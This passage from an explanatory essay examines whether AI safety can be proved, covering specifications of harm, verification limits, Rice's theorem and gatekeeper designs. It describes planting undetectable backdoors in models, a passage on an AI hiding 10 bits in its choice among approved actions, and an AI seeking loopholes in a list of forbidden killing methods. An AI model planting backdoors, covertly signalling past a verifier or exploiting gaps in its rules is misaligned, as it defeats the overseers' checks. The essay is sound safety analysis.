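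Faster verifiers and AI provers may ease the problem of scale but not this one, because they still need a property to prove.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some properties are easy to describe but practically impossible to check. One is the absence of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how a dishonest developer could give any model a backdoor that nobody could find by trying inputs.

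Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The contractor adds a rule to the model that uses digital signatures, which phones use to check that an update came from the manufacturer. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can create one. The rule approves any application in which certain unimportant digits are a valid signature on the rest of the application. Otherwise, the model answers normally. The bank could test millions of applications without triggering the rule, because triggering it would require forging a signature. But the contractor can get any application approved by changing those few digits.

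Someone who examined the inside of this model might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for certain methods that calculate randomly chosen features of the input and then learn from them. With these methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the model's weights and training data. The contractor can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so verifying the training code and inspecting the data would not reveal the backdoor. Drawing the random numbers in public should prevent this version of the attack.

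This also limits verifiers. If a fast verifier could prove, for most honestly trained models of this kind, that no small change to an application flips the decision, the bank could use it to detect a backdoor that small changes trigger. The verifier would fail on the backdoored model, because the claim is false for that model. But the theorem rules out detecting the backdoor this way, so any fast verifier must also fail on nearly all the honest models.

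The theorems rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, and they rule out only efficient tests, not searches too slow to be practical. The stronger result covers specific learning methods, which don't include those developers use to train large language models. It therefore doesn't prove that developers can hide backdoors just as well in those models, though they may be able to.

Researchers have also looked for ways to remove backdoors without detecting them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on the subject by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan. One way to see how this could be possible is to suppose that the correct answers follow a simple rule, such as

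$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r) \quad \text{for every } r.$$

Suppose the correct answer for x always equals the correct answer for x + r minus the correct answer for r. A user can then choose r at random, query the model on x + r and on r, and subtract. An attacker may have put a trigger in x, but the model never receives x itself, and the two random-looking inputs it does receive are very unlikely to contain a trigger. The user gets the right answer without learning whether the model has a backdoor. Nobody knows a rule like this for the correct answers to questions in English.

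### Turning networks into code

Another response to all these difficulties is to translate what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code. For the two-neuron network, this is easy:

- if x is below 0, return 0;
- if x is between 0 and 0.5, return x;
- otherwise, return 1 − x.

Anyone can see from this program that the output never exceeds 0.5. If people run the program instead of the network, it only has to do the job well enough, and they don't have to prove that the two are equivalent.

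Doing this for a large model would depend on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Researchers have identified some individual mechanisms in language models, but they are far from translating a whole model. They usually find these mechanisms by looking at particular inputs, so a mechanism may work differently on others.

Zhang and colleagues tested this for two of GPT-2's attention components, known as heads. Other researchers had reported that both heads look for an earlier occurrence of the same word. One head did this on all 60 test sentences and the other on 36. Zhang and colleagues then tried to prove that each head would keep attending most to the same word after tiny changes to the embeddings. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for the first head, but on only one for the second. A failed proof doesn't show that the second head's behaviour changes,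 but it means that code describing the two heads identically might be wrong about one of them.

Their method turns an observation about one input into a statement about a small region of inputs. This is a step towards checkable descriptions of networks, but it doesn't produce code. Even if someone extracted a readable program from a vision system, engineers wouldn't have a definition of a pedestrian to check it against. They could still look for rules that shouldn't be there. In a program extracted from a loan system, for example, a rule that approves any application with the right signature would be easy to spot.

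## Can danger be written into a specification?

If an oracle could instantly and correctly answer any precisely stated question about a program, anyone who could consult it would no longer need proof assistants, verifiers or tests. But to find out whether running a program would be harmless, they would still have to decide what precise question to ask.

"Is this program harmless?" is too vague to serve as a specification. "Does it ever delete a file?" is precise, but using it to test for danger would rule out every email program and allow one that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. Even a complete table of the program's output for every possible input wouldn't be enough. The specification of sorting already amounts to such a table, and it doesn't determine whether someone will use the program to sort targets for an attack.

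An oracle given a complete physical description of the Earth could answer questions about a program together with everything it touches. It could predict where every atom would be in a year, but people would still have to decide which arrangements of atoms count as harm.

Stating what danger is and proving that it's absent are therefore separate problems, and the oracle solves only the second.

### Someone else's database

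Suppose a program sends requests to database servers over the internet. One server runs an old version of MySQL with a bug that nobody has found. A certain sequence of requests, each ordinary on its own, triggers the bug and destroys the data. An engineer wants to prove that the program never sends such a sequence.

Proving that hackers can't take over the program is manageable because that property concerns only the program's own behaviour. The new property also concerns the server, so to state it the engineer needs either a description of the bug, which nobody has, or the server's complete code. With the code, a proof might be possible, but it would cover only that server, and the program can reach many others.

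The engineer can't solve this problem by requiring the program to be harmless to every possible server, because no program that sends messages could meet that requirement. For any message the program might send, somebody could write a server that deletes a hospital's records when it receives that message.

Whether a program is dangerous depends partly on the systems and people it interacts with, so the danger can change while the program stays the same. Suppose a program sends requests that trigger a bug in a server. If the server's owner fixes the bug, the program becomes harmless. The owner could also replace the server with one that provably handles any sequence of requests correctly, and then nobody would need to prove anything about the program. This is a good way to protect software, but the people who read a program's output can't be redesigned so that they provably respond well to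 it.

A specification can also leave out a danger because nobody knows about it yet. Suppose developers somehow prove that a model never explains how to make any known nerve agent. A year later, a chemist discovers that a compound in obscure pesticide research is just as deadly. The original proof is still valid, but the model may have been explaining how to make that compound all along.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, considers the rule that an AI must never kill a human. The rule's writers could list methods of killing, but the list would never be complete, and an AI with something to gain from a death would look for a method that wasn't on it. They could instead forbid the AI to cause a death, but then they would have to define "cause", including who is responsible when several things contribute. Jilk also points out that a microprocessor's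 specification does not ensure that people will use it only to build good AI.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A better-known argument concerns the second problem, proving that danger is absent. According to this argument, nobody can prove an advanced AI safe because the question of whether an AI is safe is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

The argument rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Number all possible programs, and write φₓ for the function that program number x computes. This function may be partial, meaning that it gives no answer for some inputs because the program runs forever. Let P be any set of computable functions of this kind that contains at least one of them but not all. Then no algorithm can take an arbitrary x and decide whether φₓ is in P. In symbols, the set

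$$I_P = \{x : \varphi_x \in P\}$$

is undecidable. The theorem covers only what programs compute, not how they are written. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program has more than 100 lines.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which received a lot of press coverage, applied the same reasoning to harm. The proof assumes that some algorithm can always tell whether a program will harm humans. For any program T and any input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people. The new program harms people if and only if T stops on I. So the algorithm could also tell whether any program stops on any input, which Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

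"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could run any program. It concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether to let such an AI act, and that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive rate of error.

The proof doesn't depend on HarmHumans() harming anyone. If the routine printed the letter X instead, the same steps would show that no algorithm can tell whether a program will print an X. The result is therefore about programs in general, not danger in particular. It also assumes that the first problem is solved, because a single labelled routine represents harm. In the database example, by contrast, the harmful step is an ordinary request. Even if the oracle could answer every question that Rice's theorem shows no algorithm can answer, its owner would still not know which questions to ask to detect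 harm.

The following month, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need proofs about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also write programs so that their properties are easier to prove. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that restricting a superintelligence in this way would make it useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER answers that solving these problems doesn't require the ability to run arbitrary programs.

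This reply is correct. Anyone who wants proofs can refuse to run any program that comes without one. Rice's theorem implies that a reliable policy of this kind will sometimes reject a program that meets the specification, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

Proofs can settle hard questions about individual programs. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with n internal states and two symbols can take before it stops, if it starts with a blank memory. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. A 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, used busy beavers to illustrate how hard containment would be. It mentioned about 40 five-state machines that seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, by Blanchard, Briggs and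 colleagues (2025), has since settled all of them. Its machine-checked proof decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops and establishes that S(5) is 47,176,870.

### Machines that halt, and machines that rewrite themselves

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose to avoid the theorem by using only AI systems that are certain to stop, for instance because a counter shuts them down after a fixed number of steps. If every input has L bits, an engineer could in principle run the system on all 2ᴸ inputs and have a second program, the judge, approve or reject each output. This makes the question decidable, but a 1,000-bit input has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

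Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping doesn't make a system aligned, and that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also note that the same method could produce a provably misaligned system. It guarantees outputs that the judge approves of, so with a malicious judge it would guarantee malicious outputs.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that halting machines don't help. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can check any one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time, but argues that a real guarantee would have to hold for every finite configuration of hardware. This argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

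CSER's answer also applies here. No procedure can cover all such statements, but people can prove individual ones. The induction proof for insertion sort, for example, covers lists of every finite length.

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's paper addresses a more serious worry, AI that rewrites its own code. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version of the program into the next, and let P be a safety property. The paper proves that, for certain choices of Φ and P, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor agree on P (both have it or both lack it). It concludes that even when the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be.

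This conclusion doesn't follow. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ replaces the program with one that answers only when the input is 0. The successor of a safe program is then always unsafe, so an algorithm can correctly decide whether the successor is safe by always answering "no".

The conclusion holds for some other choices of Φ, but the designers of an AI can choose Φ too. They could install a fixed checker that allows a new version to run only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. Gumbau Mezquita counts this kind of measure as a sacrifice, and it may be a large one, since some useful changes will be hard to prove anything about. The theorem still doesn't exclude this option.

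The computability argument still shows that nobody should expect a general-purpose checker to certify an arbitrary AI system, so people who want a proof have to design the system with the proof in mind. For a trained network, the main obstacles are the length of the search a proof would require and the lack of a precise question to answer. Undecidability matters less because each pass through the network takes a fixed number of steps, so a long enough search would answer any precise question about its output for inputs of a fixed size.

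### Harm as a comparison

If somebody could define harm mathematically, it could go into a specification. According to the account that philosophers accept most widely, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Leaving out some notation, the expected harm of an action is

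$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\}\big],$$

where U measures how well off the person is. U_actual is the result of the action, and U_default is what the same person would have experienced if the agent had taken some default action, such as giving no treatment. Because of the maximum, benefits to some people don't cancel out harm to others.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, Treatment 1 cures 60, and half of the other 40 recover by themselves, so 80 survive. Treatment 2 also leaves 80 survivors, so an algorithm that compares only survival rates would rate the two treatments equally.

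The formula does distinguish the two treatments. If survival is scored as 1 and death as 0, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because nobody dies after it who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, of whom about 10 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. This matches doctors' preference for Treatment 1.

This definition of harm is precise enough for a proof assistant, and Richens and colleagues used it to find drug doses that were significantly less harmful and just as effective. But the calculation requires a causal model of what would have happened to each patient otherwise, which outcome data alone can't provide. Someone also has to choose the default action.

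The formula can still give the wrong answer. Richens and colleagues compare two stories. In the first, Alice, a thief, notices that a better thief called Eve is about to steal all of Bob's $2. Alice quickly steals $1, and Eve gives up. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve but has a clear shot at Bob, and kills him painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the first story but arguably not in the second.

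But the two stories have the same equations. On a scale from 0 to 2, Bob ends up at 1 in both. He would have ended up at 0 if Alice had done nothing, and at 2 if neither woman had acted. Any formula that uses only these equations must give the same answer for both stories.

Richens and colleagues therefore offer two measures. Total harm compares Bob's situation with what would really have happened without Alice, which gives max{0, 0 − 1} = 0. Direct harm ignores Alice's effect on Eve, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. Total harm fits the shooting, while direct harm fits the theft. Richens and colleagues argue that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until someone says which kind of harm they mean.

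AI developers would face this choice between total and direct harm all the time. Suppose a chatbot gives a murderer instructions for making a poison, and another chatbot would have given the same instructions a minute later. The first chatbot's total harm is zero because the victim would have died anyway, but its direct harm is a death.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) criticises the use of a default action. A doctor might follow the standard guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a very rare and terrible allergic reaction in the patient. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues instead use a default level of well-being. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than some alternative outcome.

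This handles the doctor correctly, but someone has to choose the default level. One of their examples is a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is plausibly that the waiter gets one, so the customer does harm. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same customer does no harm, even though the causal structure is identical.

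The verdict can also depend on which actions the modeller includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car within 8 seconds. The design rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If its only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but prevented something worse. If it could also have alerted him, and he would have swerved to safety as he claims, it harmed him when he could have escaped unhurt. Beckers and colleagues aim to state exactly what the two sides disagree about, not to settle who is right.

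That would help a court examining a single accident after it has happened, but a specification has to settle the defaults and options in advance for every situation the program might encounter. This is feasible for drug dosing, where doctors can agree on a baseline, but much harder for a chatbot that answers questions about everything.

### Must a specification of harm be incomplete?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that complete specifications of harm are impossible even in principle, and tries to prove it with information theory. Let O be the truth about whether a randomly chosen situation is harmful. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain this is. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of the uncertainty disappears for someone who has the specification I. Young's theorem is that

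$$I(O; I) < H(O)$$

whenever harm is external to the specification, which means that something other than the specification determines what is harmful.

The proof is only a sketch, and its main step assumes what the theorem was supposed to prove, that an external thing must contain information the specification lacks. This isn't true in general. If a crossroads has two traffic lights and the only harmful state is both being green, harm depends on what happens to cars and not on the wording of any rule, yet the rule "never both green" captures it completely. The theorem also fails if no situation is harmful, because H(O) is then 0 and the mutual information can't be lower than that.

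Young's better argument is that people mean different things by "harm". A doctor who can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries can't look up which choice does less harm. This makes a specification hard to write. But if people disagree because there is no single right answer, the specification isn't missing a truth that exists outside it. Young acknowledges that the assumptions about external reference can be challenged, and suggests that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm.

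A specification can be incomplete and still prevent harm. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with low values indicating a more dangerous system. Suppose a program has four equally likely actions, one of which is harmful, and the specification allows only one of the three harmless ones. The ratio is only about 0.15 because the specification does not distinguish the harmful action from the two harmless ones it also forbids, yet a program that meets the specification never does harm.

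### Limits that can be proved

This suggests forbidding a broader set of behaviors that is easier to describe, instead of trying to define harm. One natural candidate is computation beyond a fixed limit. If a counter starts at N, falls by one with every step and stops the program at 0, the program can't take more than N steps. Engineers can also prove that a program never uses more than a certain amount of memory, or never opens a network connection. But they have to apply the limit to the right system. Melo and colleagues point out that a model that always stops can become part of an agent that doesn't, if another program keeps calling it.

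A network ban would solve the database problem completely, as long as nobody copied the program's output to a connected machine. Weaker limits need more care. A limit of 200 bytes per message would still let through the 156-byte file that exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime. Limiting a program's length does little to limit what it does. The five-state record holder takes 47 million steps, and according to Alfonseca and colleagues' preprint, a six-state machine takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ before it stops. Some harmful programs also need almost no resources, such as the one that sorts an attacker's targets, which would run on a pocket calculator.

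Limits on computation are most attractive for capabilities that seem to need a lot of it, such as designing a new virus. The argument for such a limit has two premises:

1. This program uses at most K operations.
2. No program that uses at most K operations has the dangerous capability.

A proof assistant can check the first. The second is about every program that anyone could ever write.

Mathematicians can prove statements like the second premise for some well-defined tasks. For example, ten different items have 3,628,800 possible orders. A program that sorts them by comparing two at a time gets one yes-or-no answer from each comparison, and 21 answers can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 orders. So no such program can sort every list of ten items with 21 comparisons.

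But a program can sort numbers without comparing any two of them, by putting them into piles by their last digit, then by the digit before it, and so on. A limit on comparisons wouldn't stop this program, because the theorem covers only sorting by comparison. Even that theorem was possible only because sorting has an exact definition. The second premise isn't yet a mathematical statement, because "designing a new virus" has no such definition. People have to estimate by experiment how much computation the capability takes, and experiments show only what known methods require.

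Those requirements fall as methods improve. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes C operations today, and that this number halves every h years. A limit of K operations then keeps the capability out of reach for

$$t = h \log_2 (C/K)$$

years. If the limit is a hundredth of today's requirement, it lasts about 6.6 years when h is one year and 3.3 years when h is six months. Nobody can deduce h from the program. Researchers have to measure it from past progress, and a single discovery could make their estimate useless overnight.

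Developers can also spend more computation after training. Melo and colleagues describe a technique that improves a finished model's reasoning by making it think for longer, so a limit on training computation alone could miss a capability that appears only in use. Anyone who relies on such a limit has to keep testing models trained just below it, and lower it if one is dangerous. The proof that the training code respects the old limit would still be valid, so developers couldn't learn from it that the limit was now too high.

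## What do proposals for provably safe AI assume about specifications?

Several researchers have proposed using proofs to make advanced AI safe, despite the difficulty of specifying harm. They would apply the proofs to the chips the AI runs on, the machines it controls, or a checker that every action has to pass, rather than to the training code.

### Hardware that runs only proven code

The boldest proposal, Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), argues that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task. However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. The proofs are also easy to check. The checker for a system called Metamath is only 300 lines of Python.

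The basic component is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets some specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware. Chips would run only programs that carry an acceptable proof, and drones, robots and laboratory machines would check for one before acting.

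Suppose terrorists want an AGI to help them release a deadly virus. Under this proposal, the AI that designs molecules would output only designs provably safe for humans. The chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each need a proof of safety before starting.

Some of these requirements are much harder to specify than others, even though they sound alike. "The machine never makes DNA without first accepting a valid proof" is a property of the machine. It can be stated in one line, and engineers could plausibly verify the software that enforces it. But it leaves open what the proof must show. If the proof must show "that this DNA is safe for humans", somebody has to write down what makes DNA safe, and the theorem then depends on how human bodies work.

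Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want humans to keep writing the specifications, with AGI helping to make sure that no desirable property is missing. They describe the coding and the proving as the really hard steps, which was reasonable in 2023. AI has since made both much easier, but it hasn't done the same for specification problems such as deciding what a drone should count as harm.

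Advocates of provably safe AI acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise. They suggest starting with properties that people already know how to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This is sensible, but even these properties can cover less than they seem to. As an example of poor security, Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that no missile could launch without the correct code would have been valid throughout that time, even though the code was easy to guess.

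They also compare their scheme to drug regulation, where a company must convince government experts that a drug is safe before selling it. But regulators rely on clinical trials, because nobody can deduce a drug's effects on patients from its formula. Automating the enforcement wouldn't remove the need for trials.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Joseph Halpern, who helped develop the causal analysis of harm. They use "safety" in its broad sense and say they don't mean the technical sense from formal methods.

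Their framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification states, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof, or at least a reliable bound, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI runs an electricity grid and proposes to switch off a spare power station to save fuel. One way to use the framework is to check each proposal as it arrives:

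1. The world model takes the current state of the grid and the proposed action, and gives every state that could follow, including those in which another power station fails.
2. The safety specification divides these states into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
3. The verifier tries to prove that no unacceptable state can follow, or that the probability of one is below a fixed limit.
4. If the verifier succeeds, the grid carries out the action. If it fails or runs out of time, a simpler backup controller takes over.

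Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a design in which the backup makes the proof much easier. Here is a simplified version without probabilities. Write W(s, a) for the set of states that the world model allows after action a in state s. Let R be a set of acceptable states such that, from any of them, the backup's own action always leads back into R. The verifier only has to check that

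$$W(s, a) \subseteq R.$$

If this holds, the AI's action keeps the grid in R. If it doesn't, the backup acts and also keeps the grid in R. By induction, a grid that starts in R never leaves it. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its actions, so it works for any AI.

The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the training code. Dalrymple and colleagues say their framework is agnostic about how people produced the AI, which can even remain uninterpretable. Even if the training code were full of bugs, or a saboteur had trained the AI to cause blackouts, each of its actions would still have to pass the same check. Checking each action avoids the mistake of inferring that a model is safe because its training code is correct, and it removes the need to verify billions of parameters.

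The proof is useful only if W includes everything that can happen and R excludes everything people would regard as harm. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. The verifier can't check this, because it has no access to effects that the model omits.

The check also leaves the AI free to choose among all the actions that pass. If 1,024 schedules for the power stations meet the specification, the AI can use its choice to send 10 bits of hidden information to anyone who knows the code. Requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one would limit the AI to giving that answer or declining, but few practical problems have just one acceptable answer.

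Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Human judges assess the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, compared with models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
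| 3 | Causal models fully audited by human experts | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests based on a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formulas in which neural networks interpret some of the concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts written by AI and audited by people | Automated search that also uses the AI's internal states |
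| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The same, but starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

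Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. An ordinary machine-checked proof is at level 9, and they consider this good enough because people can read the short checker instead of the proof.

The top levels of the other two columns are much less realistic. A specification that holds in every possible world would need no facts about ours, but almost nothing useful can meet it, as the database servers showed. Level 7 for specifications would require a formal account of everything people value. A high level in one column also doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, combining a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model only gives a rigorous proof that a black-box simulator predicts no harm.

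### A power grid with a proven limit on blackouts

Dalrymple wrote *Safeguarded AI* as the plan for a research programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme aimed to build "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI act only within proven limits. One of the proposed demonstrations was balancing electricity grids.

Take a very simplified grid with two power stations that supply 500 megawatts each, and another 500 megawatts in reserve. If one station fails, the reserve replaces it. If both fail in the same hour, there is a blackout. Engineers repair any failure before the next hour begins. According to the world model, each station fails in any given hour with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, independently of the other. A year has 8,760 hours, so

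$$P(\text{blackout within a year}) \;\le\; 8{,}760 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 0.00009.$$

This is just under 10⁻⁴, the limit that Dalrymple uses in an example specification. The calculation applies only if the AI never runs down the reserve in normal operation, and the gatekeeper would enforce this condition. For example, it would reject a proposal to cut the reserve to 400 megawatts, because a single failure would then leave the grid 100 megawatts short.

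The conclusion that blackouts are rare enough rests on premises of very different kinds:

| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| The gatekeeper rejects any action that would cut the reserve below 500 megawatts | Proof |
| If the other premises are true, the yearly risk is below 10⁻⁴ | Proof |
| Each station fails in at most 1 hour in 10,000 | Measurement |
| The sensors report the reserve correctly | Measurement |
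| The two stations fail independently | Judgement, with some help from records |
| Nothing else causes blackouts | Judgement |
| Blackouts are the harm that matters | Judgement |
| A yearly risk of 10⁻⁴ is acceptable | Judgement |

The measurements are much less certain than the proofs. If a station runs for 30,000 hours (about 3.4 years) without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 per hour. That leaves 5% doubt about one premise of an argument that the risk of a blackout is below 0.01%.

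A wrong judgement can do more damage. Suppose a storm knocks out both stations together in one hour out of 100,000. The yearly risk of a blackout would then be about 8%, more than 800 times the limit. The proof would still be valid, because it assumed that such storms don't happen.

The specification itself also needs care. Dalrymple's example doesn't limit harm as such. It limits harm to people who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing:

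$$P\big(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_{\text{AI}}(v) \ \text{and not}\ \text{Harmed}_{\text{nothing}}(v)\big) < 10^{-4},$$

where v is any person and the probability covers everything that the world model leaves uncertain. This is the same kind of comparison as in the counterfactual definition of harm, so somebody again has to choose the default.

Suppose a grid controller's specification says that no customer may be harmed compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The specification is worthless if "harmed" means losing power at some point during the year and "nothing" means that nobody controls the grid. An uncontrolled grid would soon collapse and every customer would lose power anyway, so no blackout would count as harm. An AI that cut off every hospital on its first day would meet the specification. The comparison should presumably be with what the human operators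 would have done, but then the world model has to include the operators.

Dalrymple acknowledges that a method for making AI certifiably follow any specification would also work for bad ones. The plan called for tight security around the machine-learning part of the programme, on the grounds that success there would make AI easier to misuse. It also included research on how the people affected could deliberate over which risks to accept.

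### Can anyone model the world well enough?

One objection is that proofs need exact rules, and we rarely have such rules for the physical world. Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it can't hurt anyone, though such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Living things are even harder to describe exactly. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple bacterium, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells.

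Even with a perfect set of rules, a proof would need data to start from. Researchers who mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. So a proof about how a chatbot's answer will affect its readers can't start from a complete description of their brains.

A world model doesn't have to be exact. The grid model, for example, only has to include the possibility that a power station will fail, not predict when. In general, the proof is sound as long as W(s, a) contains the state that actually occurs, no matter how many other states it contains. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour. The world model would list a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to prove safety for every one.

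As with the drivers in a model of a street, though, engineers have to leave out some possibilities, or the verifier will reject every action. People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would undermine earlier safety tests. It would also undermine a world model based on the old behaviour.

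In the original ARIA plan, Dalrymple partly avoided this problem by seeking applications in areas that scientists already understand, where measurements are available and small initial differences don't swamp the prediction. Electricity grids and supply chains are plausible candidates, but open-ended conversation isn't. For chatbots, the framework leaves most of the problem unsolved. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust specification of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on many facts about the world.

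They also propose to include doubts about the world model in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that the system is safe for n steps in the model, then the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This is a reasonable way to acknowledge uncertainty, but the model has to be very accurate. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is only about 90%. Raising it to 99.99% requires an ε of about one in a billion. Engineers watching a single grid would need more than 28,000 years without an error to be 95% confident of that figure, so in practice somebody would have to rely on judgment.

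Guarantees over shorter periods look better. Over one day, or 288 steps, an ε of one in a million gives a 99.97% guarantee. But renewing that guarantee every day for a year brings it back to 90%, unless each renewal uses new data to correct the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to compare what happens with what the model predicted, and to switch to the backup if the two differ. That would catch many errors before they did damage, but it can't undo a sudden one, and the backup has to work in conditions the model didn't predict.

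They also reply that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out a dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough world model must be possible too. This doesn't seem to follow, because the AI needs accurate predictions for only one plan that works, while the defenders' model has to cover every plan that might. The AI's knowledge may also exist only as billions of numbers in a network, which people can't audit the way they can audit a written model.

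Proponents' best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If an engineer has written down that two power stations fail independently, a meteorologist can read the assumption and object. Nobody can read and object to an assumption that is only implicit in a neural network's training data.

### Whether moving the problem helps

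Hatfield-Dodds told supporters of the three-part design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because they now have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

He is right that the problem has moved, but the new problem is sometimes easier. For the grid, engineers have to work out how power stations fail instead of predicting what an inscrutable AI will do. Power station failures are much more familiar, and there are decades of records on them. Threat modelling would also be the natural way to decide what to include in the world model.

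He uses DNA synthesis as an example of replacing one problem with a harder one. He estimates that it would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology before a machine could meet a requirement to prove its DNA safe for humans. Biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body is, let alone what any new sequence would do to the body.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss an ambitious version of this requirement and a modest one. In the ambitious version, the system has to reject every sequence that people could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. This requires a world model of "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which is more or less an entire science. The modest version is a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If experts supply a list of forbidden sequences, engineers only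 have to prove that the machine's output never matches an entry, which they could do today. However, the list wouldn't include pathogens that nobody has discovered.

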